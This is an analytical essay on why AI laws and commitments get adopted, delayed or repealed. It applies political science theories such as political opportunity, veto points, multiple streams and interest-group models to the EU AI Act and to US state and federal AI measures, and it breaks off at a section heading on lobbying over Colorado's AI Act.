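# Why AI governance measures are adopted, and how to test the explanations

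## What counts as a measure, as adoption and as an explanation

An AI governance measure is a law, executive order, official rule or formal commitment that constrains or steers how people build or use artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the important ones are recent. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which covers AI across the whole economy, in 2024. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, and several states have legislated in its place. California, New York and Illinois now have statutes for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Many other proposals have failed, and some governments have postponed or rewritten laws they had already passed.

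Observers attribute these results to a temporary political opportunity, company lobbying, an accident that frightened voters, a persistent legislator, or one government copying another. Two of these explanations can seem to conflict when they answer different questions. For example, one may explain why a legislature passed any bill, and the other why the governor insisted on a weaker one. Before judging them, a reader needs to know what kind of measure is being explained, which moment counts as its adoption, and what the alternative was.

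### Kinds of measure

A statute is harder to adopt and to undo than an executive order. A majority of legislators must vote for a statute, usually in two chambers, and only a new statute or a court can then remove it. An executive order directs the executive branch and needs one signature, and a later president can revoke it alone. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order assigned a Justice Department team to contest state AI laws and denied part of a federal broadband fund to any state with "onerous" rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It did not cancel any state's law, because only Congress or a court could do that.

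Official rules come from agencies acting under a statute. Colorado's legislators, for example, let the state's attorney general decide the content and format of the notices that companies must give people after an automated decision goes against them, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explained.

A voluntary commitment binds only those who sign it, and mostly through reputation. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal safety controls, dedicated safety teams, outside evaluation and oversight by company boards. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) contrasted the Accord's self-regulation with Colorado's legally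 enforceable duties. An explanation of the Accord must cover why six firms and a president agreed to it, whereas an explanation of a statute must cover how a majority formed, which can happen over the objections of the firms the statute will bind. Evidence that supports one explanation may therefore have no bearing on the other.

Company safety policies are the furthest removed from government. A developer writes down which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them, and it can change the document at any time. Such a policy counts as a measure only if the company has formally committed to it, and the adopter is then a firm, which has a board and competitors instead of voters. Some of these policies are now required by law. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Tam (2026) noted in *United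 States*, so they now have a legal duty there to produce a document that companies used to write by choice.

### From proposal to repeal

A state bill in the United States is introduced and then goes to a committee, where a great many bills fail. Colorado's legislators call this "postponed indefinitely". *Summary of Legislation* (Vivek, 2026), a staff review of the state's 2026 session, lists three bills on police access to identifying data and two on data centres that were postponed indefinitely. A bill that survives needs a majority in each chamber and then goes to the governor, who can sign or veto it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, in 2024. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, got a successor, SB 53, enacted the following year (MultiState, *2025 Enacted AI Laws*, 2025).

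A law's text can change after it is signed. New York's governor has often agreed to sign a bill only if legislators promptly amend it, through a "chapter amendment". Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act, the state's frontier-model law. The text she signed on 19 December 2025 covered companies based on their spending on computing. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that legislators had already promised to replace that test with a threshold of $500 million in revenue, lower the penalties and create an oversight office. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A researcher who read only the December text would be trying to explain provisions that will never apply to any company.

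A law also has a date on which it takes effect, and often later dates on which particular duties begin. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers need no safety framework or audit under it until 1 January 2028, according to another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). EU law distinguishes a regulation's entry into force, which comes soon after publication in the Official Journal, from its application, which begins on dates fixed in the text. The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), entered into force on 1 August 2024, with application in four steps from February 2025 to August 2027.

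Colorado's AI legislation has gone through nearly every stage. Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, on 17 May 2024, but he had reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session they agreed only to move the date to June 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a lighter replacement, SB 26-189, so the original never took effect. The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state adopted its final rules in November, but a court order in a suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on the company's motion, according to the law firm Moore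 & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The order limits enforcement but leaves the statute valid, as Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) pointed out.

A measure is adopted when it becomes binding or is formally accepted. For a state law, this is normally when the governor signs it, even if the first duties begin much later. For an EU regulation, it is when the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, give final approval. For the Accord, it is when the companies sign. Passage by one chamber comes before adoption, while entry into force, enforcement, delay, amendment and repeal come after it, and each of these later steps may have its own causes.

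Most federal activity has stopped short of adoption. The best-known failure is a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, a measure that would have shaped AI policy by forbidding other measures. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip it from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers were circulating similar language again that November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Over the following year, the main attempts to override state laws were an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of them a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

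*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills on frontier AI that were open in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They take control in January 2027. Bills that the outgoing Congress has not enacted by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

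| Measure | Main dates | Status on 5 December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024; amendment in force 27 July 2026 | Partly applied; high-risk rules wait until December 2027 and August 2028 | European Union |
| California SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it in 2024 | Dead | MultiState |
| California SB 53 | Governor signed it on 29 September 2025 | In effect since January 2026 | Tam |
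| New York RAISE Act | Governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and the final version on 27 March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | National Law Review |
| Illinois SB 315 | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Colorado AI Act | Governor signed it on 17 May 2024 and its replacement on 14 May 2026 | Repealed before taking effect; replacement starts 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Morrison Foerster |
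| US moratorium on state AI laws | Senate struck it on 1 July 2025 | Failed; no later version has become law | Broadband Breakfast |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary; deadline for hiring outside auditors is 31 December | Mondaq |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Introduced 23 July 2026; a sponsor outlined a revision on 19 November | Pending | Broadband Breakfast |
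| MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act (federal) | Both appeared in the week of 4 December 2026 | Pending; SAFE AI is still a discussion draft | Hashim and colleagues |

### Why this, why now, why in this form

"Why did SB 53 pass?" can mean at least three things, depending on the alternative the asker has in mind. The asker may want to know why California enacted this law rather than none, why it did so in 2025 rather than 2024, or why legislators settled on transparency and reporting duties rather than something stricter. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in 1980 that a why-question always comes with a set of alternatives, which the speaker usually leaves unstated.

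Which facts can count as an explanation depends on the contrast being explained. Wiener wrote both the 2024 bill and the 2025 bill, and Newsom had the final decision on both. Democrats held the legislature in both years, and the state was home to several of the leading AI companies throughout. Because these facts did not change, none of them, taken alone, can explain why one bill failed in 2024 and the other succeeded in 2025. But they are good candidates for explaining why California legislated while Congress did not. Even between the two years, political conditions were not the only possible difference, because the second bill also had a different text. Either could explain the change in outcome, and the dates alone cannot separate them.

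An explanation of why a measure took one form rather than another can be mistaken for an explanation of why it was adopted at all, as with New York's RAISE Act. According to the New York Law Journal (2025), strong pressure from technology companies led the governor to temper the act, which ended up going no further in substance than California's law. If that is right, the pressure explains the act's form, but it can hardly explain why New York has such an act at all, since the companies were pushing the other way.

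Timing should be explained separately because some causes change only the date of adoption. Suppose a scandal led a legislature to pass a bill in June that it would otherwise have passed the following spring. The scandal explains why the law passed when it did, but not why the state has the law. Someone who waited for a scandal to get a similar law passed elsewhere would be misreading the case.

A cause here means something whose absence would have changed the result. David Lewis gave this counterfactual idea its best-known modern statement in 1973. To test a supposed cause, one imagines the same situation without it, keeping everything else as close as possible to what happened, and asks whether the outcome would still have come about. A campaign may have been loud, well funded and on the winning side, and still have made no difference. Nobody can observe the imagined situation, so the evidence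 has to be indirect, either from similar cases where the factor was missing or from traces of its effect in the case itself. Causal claims will often be about likelihood, for example that adoption would have been less likely without the campaign.

Under the simple version of the test, a factor is a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it. The Senate's 99–1 vote to drop the moratorium shows a weakness in this test. Removing any one of the 99 votes would not have saved the moratorium, so no single vote counts as a cause, yet together the votes plainly decided the outcome. The same problem arises if two pressures would each have been enough alone, for example a revolt by state governors and a revolt within the majority party. One solution is to ask what would have happened without both. Another is to define the outcome more precisely and ask why the Senate dropped the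 moratorium by 99 to 1 rather than by a handful of votes. This helps explain what moved senators from the party that had proposed it, because a factor that made no difference to whether the moratorium fell may still have had a large effect on the margin.

### One law, three verdicts

The AI Act shows how much it matters which stage a researcher records. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are either stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, or AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026.

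In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone these rules. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June 2026, and the Council then approved it. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. It postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

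A data set that records adoption by the end of 2024 counts the case as a success, whatever happened later. If the outcome is instead "high-risk duties apply on the date that the law first set", the case is a reversal. If it is "binding AI rules are in place by December 2026", the case is a partial success. The first provisions have applied since February and August 2025, as the law firm King & Spalding noted in *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), but the high-risk rules do not yet apply. In the National Law Review (2026), a lawyer warned organisations against treating the amendment as a broad pause.

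The amendment can be read a fourth way, by its strictness, and the result is mixed. It softened a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI, and it moved most AI in machinery out of the Act's direct reach. But it also banned, from December 2026, AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented this ban as part of the same package. Coding the amendment simply as "deregulation" would leave out the ban.

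These choices change what needs explaining. Explaining the success of 2024 means accounting for an agreement between Parliament and Council, and events of 2025 are irrelevant. To explain the reversal, we have to find something that changed between 2024 and 2026, so features of EU institutions that stayed the same cannot explain it on their own.

The official reasons for the delay divide along similar lines. In the regulation's recitals (the numbered statements of reasons that precede its articles), the legislators blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The Council presented the law as part of a wider drive to simplify EU legislation, which it attributed to a call by EU leaders in October 2024 and to reports on competitiveness and the single market by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. Late standards could explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and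 the existing bans were not. The simplification drive could explain why the Commission was willing to reopen the Act. Neither explains the new prohibition, for which the legislators cited the spread of "nudification" apps. The adopters gave all these reasons in public for their own decision, so the reasons are evidence about the causes but fall well short of proof.

A delay is also a provisional outcome. Colorado's legislators postponed their law by a few months, then repealed it before the new starting date. A researcher who stopped collecting data in early 2026 would have recorded Colorado's law as "delayed", and the EU's high-risk rules have the same status now. Researchers can deal with this by recording the date of every stage and the date on which each outcome was observed.

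### How often bills pass

An explanation of why one law passed also needs a base rate, the share of bills that pass. American state legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and 38 states enacted roughly 100 laws, or about one bill in ten, according to Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026), in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposes many of these bills, counted 1,134 introduced and 131 enacted, or nearly 12 per cent.

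A narrower count gives a similar figure. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) tracked only the 210 bills that bore on industry and listed 20 as enacted, just under 10 per cent. It counted a bill as enacted once both chambers had passed it, so the 20 include nine bills in California and New York that still awaited a governor's decision. Counting only signed bills, the rate was about 5 per cent (11 of 210). SB 53 and the RAISE Act were among the nine, and both later became law. SB 1047 had reached the same stage a year earlier and was vetoed. The count also excludes laws that only extended an earlier law's effective date, so it omits Colorado's 2025 postponement, an important event for anyone studying that state.

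The totals agree on roughly ten per cent partly by luck, because the bills differ. Gluck and colleagues showed that about 70 per cent of the 1,033 bills the National Conference of State Legislatures tracked in 2025 placed no obligation on industry. Many concerned state agencies' own use of AI. The passage rate for such bills is a poor guide to whether a bill imposing audits on the largest AI companies would pass.

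Most bills fail, so a failure rarely needs a special cause, and a writer who credits a lobbying campaign with killing a bill should first show that the bill had better than ordinary prospects. The unit of counting matters as much as the definition. If the unit is the state instead of the bill, 38 out of 50 enacted something, so the first answer to why a particular state passed an AI law in 2025 is that about three-quarters of states did. If the unit is a proposal pursued over several years, SB 1047 and SB 53 may count as one eventual success instead of a failure and a success. The odds also vary by state. Across the five most common topics, New York legislators considered 76 bills and passed relatively few, while Texas legislators considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter.

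## Explanations from political structure

A structural explanation attributes a measure to conditions that its supporters did not choose, such as which party holds the legislature or how many separate votes a bill must pass. Supporters still matter in these explanations, but mainly as people whose efforts could succeed only under some conditions. Much of the vocabulary now used to discuss AI laws, including "opportunity", "window" and "opening", comes from older research of this kind, some of which was not about legislation.

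### Political opportunity

The idea of political opportunity goes back to *The Conditions of Protest Behavior in American Cities* (Eisinger 1972), a working paper that became a journal article in 1973. Peter Eisinger, a political scientist, wanted to know why some cities saw more protest than others. He attributed the difference partly to "the openings, weak spots, barriers, and resources of the political system itself". Cities differed in whether they gave ordinary residents ways to influence decisions.

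Eisinger sampled 43 cities with between 100,000 and one million residents, searched six months of their local newspapers from 1968, and found 120 protests against city government. He compared two hypotheses. If people protest out of frustration, the most closed cities should have the most protests. If they protest out of impatience, protests should be most common in cities with a mix of open and closed features, where pressure might work but the ordinary channels are slow.

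The evidence leaned towards impatience. Of the cities with an elected mayor, who has to please voters, 65 per cent had three or more protests, compared with 31 per cent of those run by a council-hired manager. But protest was also more common where managers, proprietors and officials made up a small share of the workforce, which Eisinger took to mean that few people had the skills and status that bring influence. The relationships were modest, with three features of formal government together accounting for 17 per cent of the variation in protest.

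Later writers, including Meyer (2004) in the review *Protest and Political Opportunities*, often describe Eisinger's study as one of riots. Eisinger deliberately excluded riots because other researchers had found that they depended on little except the size of a city's Black population, and because he saw protest as a calculated tactic that kept the threat of violence implicit. He found that officials met or spoke to protesters in 58 per cent of cases and made concessions in 15 per cent. Applied to AI, his results suggest that a partly open government will attract campaigns and give them a hearing, but they offer much less reason to expect it to pass a law.

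The sociologist Doug McAdam used a broader version of the idea in a 1982 book on the US civil rights movement. In Meyer's summary of the book, the southern cotton economy collapsed, Black Americans moved to northern cities, and lynchings declined. Organising became less dangerous, and politicians had more reason to want Black votes. The Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against school segregation then encouraged people to think they could win.

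Opportunity was only one of three conditions in this model. *Politics of Black Insurgency, 1930-1975* (McAdam and Moore, 1989) gives the other two as the level of organisation among the aggrieved group and its shared judgement of its chances. McAdam later complained that researchers had applied the model mechanically. *Revisiting the U.S. Civil Rights Movement* (McAdam, 1999) points out that a change in institutions cannot compel anyone to act, and makes action more likely only if people interpret the change as an opening. McAdam also thought that scholars had neglected threats, which in a democracy can move people to act as readily as openings do.

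To explain an AI law with McAdam's model, a researcher has to identify a change that the advocates did not cause, such as an election result or a split in the governing party, and also show that an organised group noticed the change and acted on it.

Sidney Tarrow, another scholar of protest, supplied the most widely used definition. His 1994 version, quoted in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity* (Meyer and Minkoff 2004), defines opportunities as "consistent – but not necessarily formal or permanent" dimensions of the political environment that give people incentives for collective action by affecting their expectations of success or failure. Because the definition centers on expectations, a researcher can look for evidence of them. If an election created an opportunity for AI legislation, advocates should have become more hopeful, and their plans, budgets or emails from the time may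 show it.

Scholars have disagreed about which dimensions to include. According to Kriesi, a political scientist, Tarrow listed three in 1983: formal access, the stability of political alignments, and the availability of allies. By 1989 he had added conflict among elites. McAdam reduced the competing lists to four dimensions in 1996.

| Dimension | What it covers | Possible example in AI policy |
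|---|---|---|
| Openness of institutions | How easily outsiders can get a hearing, a sponsor and a vote | States that consider AI bills every year, while Congress has passed no general AI law |
| Stability of elite alignments | Whether the governing coalition holds together | Republican senators voting against their own party's moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 |
| Elite allies | Whether people with power will take up the cause | Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's frontier-model bills |
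| Repression | Whether the state can and will punish those who organise | Rarely relevant to AI campaigners in democracies |

Some of these features hardly change over decades, and others can change within a month. Meyer observed that researchers usually use the stable features to compare places and the volatile ones to follow one movement over time. For AI measures, stable features suit a comparison of California with Congress, and volatile ones suit a comparison of California in 2024 with California in 2025. Critics regard the theory as too loose to refute because someone who can pick any feature after the event can always find one that fits.

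### Organising is one thing, winning another

Campaigners may find it easier to recruit supporters at times when policy is hard to change. Meyer's research on the American movement against nuclear weapons found that activists reached the widest public when the government was most hostile and had closed the usual routes of influence, which was also when they were least likely to get the policies they wanted. Visible protest was least likely when a president welcomed activists and appointed officials who favoured arms control.

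Civil rights and the women's movement followed a different pattern, in which government openings encouraged protest and protest encouraged reform. Meyer argued that scholars tended to merge the two kinds of opportunity because they built the theory largely on these cases. Even the civil rights record is mixed. Jenkins, Jacobs and Agnone (2003), in *Political Opportunities and African-American Protest, 1948–1997*, found that protest rose with divided government and sympathetic allies, and fell as Black Americans gained influence through routine access in Congress.

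There is less evidence on whether political opportunity helps movements win policy than on whether it helps them organise. Meyer's review lists eleven studies that tested political opportunity against other explanations. Five supported it, four did not, and two were mixed. Only two of the eleven examined policy outcomes, and their results differed. One found that sympathetic allies helped homeless people's campaigns in American cities, while the other found that formal openings mattered less to states' adoption of women's suffrage than changing ideas about women's roles. In *Protest and Opportunities*, a book on what movements achieve, Kolb concluded that after two decades of work researchers could be sure only that "some political opportunities matter sometimes". Kolb also noted that scholars had developed the theory to explain how movements arise, and that it does little to explain how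 protest turns into law.

Two effects of protest movements are easy to miss. Protest may change what legislators discuss without changing what they decide. Protests against the Vietnam War, for example, led Congress to vote more often on whether to continue the war, but not to vote to end it. A movement may also succeed by preventing a policy change.

The moratorium fight of 2025 resembles this last case. Opponents of the proposed ban on state AI laws had an urgent threat to organise against, and they won when the Senate dropped it. Their victory kept existing law in place, but it did not show that a federal statute regulating AI had become easier to pass. In general, the size of a campaign on AI is a poor guide to whether a legislature is ready to adopt anything.

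### Where a bill can be blocked

Political scientists who study institutions pay less attention to campaigners and more to how many actors can block a change. The best-known general argument, made by George Tsebelis in 2002, is that policy is harder to change when more actors must agree and when their preferences are further apart. This applies to deregulation as much as to regulation.

A bill can be blocked at many points in Congress. It needs committee approval, a majority in the House, in most cases 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A small group can therefore stop a federal AI law, and the same obstacles protect state laws from a federal override. The sponsors of the 2025 moratorium put it in a budget bill, which can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but it still failed. The administration then turned to an executive order, which needs no votes in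 Congress. In this case, political structure explains why the measure took the form of an executive order better than it explains why the administration wanted a measure at all.

One-party control of both chambers and the governorship removes some of the obstacles to enacting AI laws. California, New York and Illinois all had Democratic governors and Democratic majorities in both chambers when they enacted their frontier-model laws. But California also had this arrangement in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Democrats also held all three in Colorado while the state adopted, delayed and replaced its AI Act. One-party control therefore leaves the governor with a separate decision, and a majority that can easily pass a law can also easily reopen it.

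Legislatures also differ in their capacity to write technical laws. Political scientists measure this "professionalism" with the Squire Index, which compares a legislature's pay, staff and days in session with those of Congress. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, ranked 43 states on the index and counted the AI bills introduced in each during the 2023–24 regular sessions. California, New York and Massachusetts were near the top on both measures. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho ranked lower on professionalism, and each had one AI bill.

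Exceptions included Virginia, which ranked 33rd in professionalism but fifth in AI bills, and Texas, which ranked 24th and seventh. Capacity is also hard to separate from party, because Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures and Republicans eight of the ten least professional. The bigger limitation is that Langehennig counted all introduced bills, whether or not they passed. More staff may well lead to more bills but not necessarily to more laws, as New York's low passage rate in 2025 suggests. Idaho had only one AI bill in 2023–24, yet in 2019 it was the first state to legislate on AI in pretrial risk assessment.

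The most important restriction in the European Union is that, with few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. Parliament and the Council can ask for a proposal and can amend or reject one, but they cannot introduce their own. Anyone who wants an EU law on AI, or wants to weaken an existing one, must therefore persuade the Commission first. For example, the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules began with a Commission proposal in November 2025.

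Who can introduce a measure affects how surprising its adoption is. Any American state legislator can introduce an AI bill, which is one reason most such bills fail. A European Commission proposal has already been screened in a way those bills have not, so its adoption needs less explanation than the enactment of a typical state bill. For EU measures, the harder question is usually why the Commission proposed them.

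### Kingdon's streams and the AI Act

In a 1984 book, John Kingdon tried to explain how issues reach the political agenda in Washington. He assumed that policymakers are short of time and information and often do not know what they want. Under these conditions, he argued, three processes run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise solutions, often before anyone has a use for them. In the politics stream, governments change, and interest groups and the public mood shift. When the three streams come together, a policy window opens briefly. A policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time and reputation in a particular proposal, has to join the problem to the solution and the politics before the window closes.

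*Artificial intelligence on the European Commission's agenda* (Cvetkovska, 2021), an undergraduate thesis at Leiden University, used this multiple streams framework to study the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. It relied on the political scientist Nicole Herweg's adaptation of the framework for the EU, which sets a test for when each stream is ripe, meaning that it can contribute to a change.

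The problem stream is ripe if policymakers have learned that they should act from an indicator, a focusing event (a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem) or feedback on existing policy. For AI, criticism of existing law comes closest to meeting this test. By 2018 the legal scholar Philipp Hacker was arguing that EU anti-discrimination law did not deal adequately with biased algorithms, such as hiring tools that associate being a good candidate with a particular gender or race.

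The policy stream is ripe when at least one solution is workable and broadly acceptable to a range of actors. In 2018 the Commission set up an expert group from universities, companies and civil society, and the group produced a definition of AI. Legal scholars at the time mostly proposed extending existing rules, such as data protection law. By 2020, when the Commission published a White Paper on AI, a separate law had become a realistic option.

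Herweg simplified the politics stream. The EU has little shared national mood, so the stream is ripe once the Commission commits itself to the issue. A policy window can also open when a new Commission takes office or when the Commission publishes its annual work programme. The Commission that took office in 2019 under Ursula von der Leyen committed itself by making "a Europe fit for the digital age" one of its priorities, and it published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021.

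The sequence fits the framework, but some of the fit was inevitable. The Commission necessarily committed itself to the subject by publishing a proposal, so finding the politics stream ripe adds little. The policy stream is more informative, because the proposal could have appeared without the expert group and the White Paper that preceded it. The entrepreneur is the hardest element to identify. Kingdon had individuals in mind, whereas Ballereau (2026), in *The Power of Framing*, argues that EU institutions can be active entrepreneurs themselves. If the Commission was the entrepreneur, it also controlled access to the agenda, which makes it difficult to separate the structure from the people working within it, as is usually done.

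The framework also explains little of what happened after April 2021. Parliament and the Council negotiated for about three years, during which ChatGPT brought general-purpose AI to public attention. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the final Act as a hybrid that joins rules for general-purpose models to a law designed mainly around product safety. A second window during the negotiations may explain those rules, but it cannot explain the original proposal.

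The framework implies that AI measures elsewhere can be adopted only if an acceptable draft exists before the opportunity arises. A frightening incident should lead to hearings and task forces in a state where nobody has a bill ready, but may lead to a law in a state with a finished bill.

### Why early AI bills won votes from both parties

Block points matter more when the parties disagree, and in the early years of American AI policy they mostly did not. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why, and what began to divide them, using a survey of state legislators and case studies of AI regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022.

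The survey invitation went to 7,355 legislators in December 2021. About 2 per cent responded, representing 129 offices in 44 states, none of them in California or Texas, and Republicans were somewhat over-represented. The parties were close on general questions. About 65 per cent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference by party, and 73 per cent regarded its social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties differed more over methods of regulation and particular uses of AI. Among Democrats, 67 per cent preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of Republicans. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 per cent of Republicans.

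For the case studies, the researchers started with 19 enacted AI measures, five of which regulated the use of AI, and studied four. They looked for four "partisan triggers": how legislators defined the problem, which policy tool they chose, who testified, and which established policy area the bill belonged to.

Idaho's 2019 law covered software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. The sponsor, a Republican, first wanted developers to show that their tools were free from bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was the issue and doubted that anyone could prove its absence. Supporters amended the bill to require only that the public could see how the tools worked, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously. A trade group for bail insurers was central to drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release people without bail,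 so in this case an established industry wanted AI regulated.

In Illinois, by contrast, some Republican opposition emerged later. In 2019 legislators of both parties backed a bill that made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later an amendment required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

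Colorado provides the closest comparison because it considered two AI bills a year apart. A 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on party lines. Ten insurance associations opposed it or sought radical changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. In 2022, a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools won Republican votes. Six academics supported it, only two witnesses opposed it, and police organisations were divided. Jacobson and colleagues also credit its sponsors with attaching the bill to education as well as policing. They call this "subsystem shopping", which means choosing the policy area where a new issue will meet the least resistance.

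The Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses, industry opposition and policy area, so two cases cannot show which difference mattered. Both became law, and Democrats controlled the legislature and did not need Republican votes, so the triggers can explain the vote margins in Colorado but hardly why the bills passed. Where a bill needs votes from both parties, as most do in the US Senate, the same triggers could decide whether it passes. The researchers chose only enacted measures and acknowledge that they could not observe bills that failed because of partisanship. Early statistical work that they cite also found no clear effect of one-party control on which states adopted AI laws.

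They argue that the consensus ended because AI became linked to issues, such as racial justice, on which the parties already had fixed positions, industry lobbying became better organised, and bills moved from notices and disclosure to stronger duties. The Illinois and Colorado cases contain early signs of all three changes. The evidence for the years after 2022 is less direct, since it comes from opinion surveys and federal events rather than further case studies.

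Jacobson and colleagues argue that bipartisan agreement on AI laws was possible because AI was new, belonged to no party and had no settled policy area. But they attribute the agreement itself to the choices of the policy entrepreneurs who used those conditions. Citing the study as proof that the political environment produced these laws leaves out the entrepreneurs' role.

### When the advocates are the same and the results differ

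The best reason to prefer a structural explanation is that advocates often vary less than their results do. Meyer and William Gamson suggested in 1996 that activists are like founders of small businesses, who are too optimistic, keep trying and usually fail. If this is right, persistent campaigners are present in successful and unsuccessful years alike, so their persistence cannot explain the difference. Similarly, if a national organisation takes the same model bill and staff to ten legislatures and succeeds in three, its skill is a poor explanation of why those three passed the bill.

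California's two frontier-model bills had the same author, Scott Wiener, and reached the same governor, Gavin Newsom, under the same majority party, but Newsom vetoed the first and signed the second. A structural explanation of the difference has to identify something outside the advocates' control that changed between the two decisions. One candidate is the attempt in Congress in mid-2025 to bar state AI laws, which may have made a state law more attractive to Newsom. Because the second bill also differed from the first, the explanation would need evidence that the attempt in Congress affected his decision.

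The argument depends on the assumption that the advocates were equal. Organisations tend to send their best people and most of their money to places where they expect to win, so the places that passed a law are likely to have had both stronger campaigns and better opportunities. The structural case is most convincing when there is evidence that the campaigns were alike in staff, spending and text before the results were known. Otherwise, a failure may reflect a weaker campaign as easily as a closed legislature.

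## Explanations from interests, events and individuals

Party control did not change in Colorado while the state adopted, delayed and replaced its AI Act, so a change in party control cannot explain what happened. People who followed the law have credited business lobbying, a federal lawsuit, worries about the state's economy and the choices of two politicians. Explanations like these focus on organised interests, events or individuals, and evidence can count against any of them.

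### Who pays and who gains

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry things it cannot get in the market, such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors and curbs on substitute products. A few firms with a lot at stake will pay to get such rules. The public bears the cost in higher prices, but each person loses too little to make it worth learning about the rules or organising against them. Stigler tested the idea on American states' weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks and where trucks were less of a threat to the railways.

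Stigler expected firms to seek regulation when the terms suit them, though people often take his theory to mean that firms resist it. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever sought rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Stigler's theory implies that executives will ask for regulation if it burdens their rivals more or replaces something worse. A federal draft bill of June 2026 fits this reasoning, since it would have imposed duties on the largest AI developers but also overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups supported the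 draft, while consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised the override. The trade groups' support for the draft does not show that they shaped it.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson kept Stigler's economic logic in a 1980 book but doubted that industry always wins. He classified rules by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few benefit and many bear the costs, the result is "client politics", the situation Stigler described. When one small group benefits and another bears the costs, both organise and fight each other. When both costs and benefits are spread widely, neither side has much reason to organise, and the idea's general popularity matters more. The hardest laws to pass give small benefits to many people and impose large costs on a few. Wilson thought these need an entrepreneur who can rouse the public,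 often with the help of a scandal.

The Colorado AI Act seems to belong in the last group. It would have protected job applicants, tenants and borrowers, who rarely know that an algorithm has assessed them, at the expense of identifiable companies. But it also covered organisations that merely use AI, such as hospitals, banks and insurers, so it spread the costs more widely than a rule for developers alone would have. A researcher who classifies the Act after seeing the result can therefore justify either classification.

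### Lobbying over the Colorado AI Act

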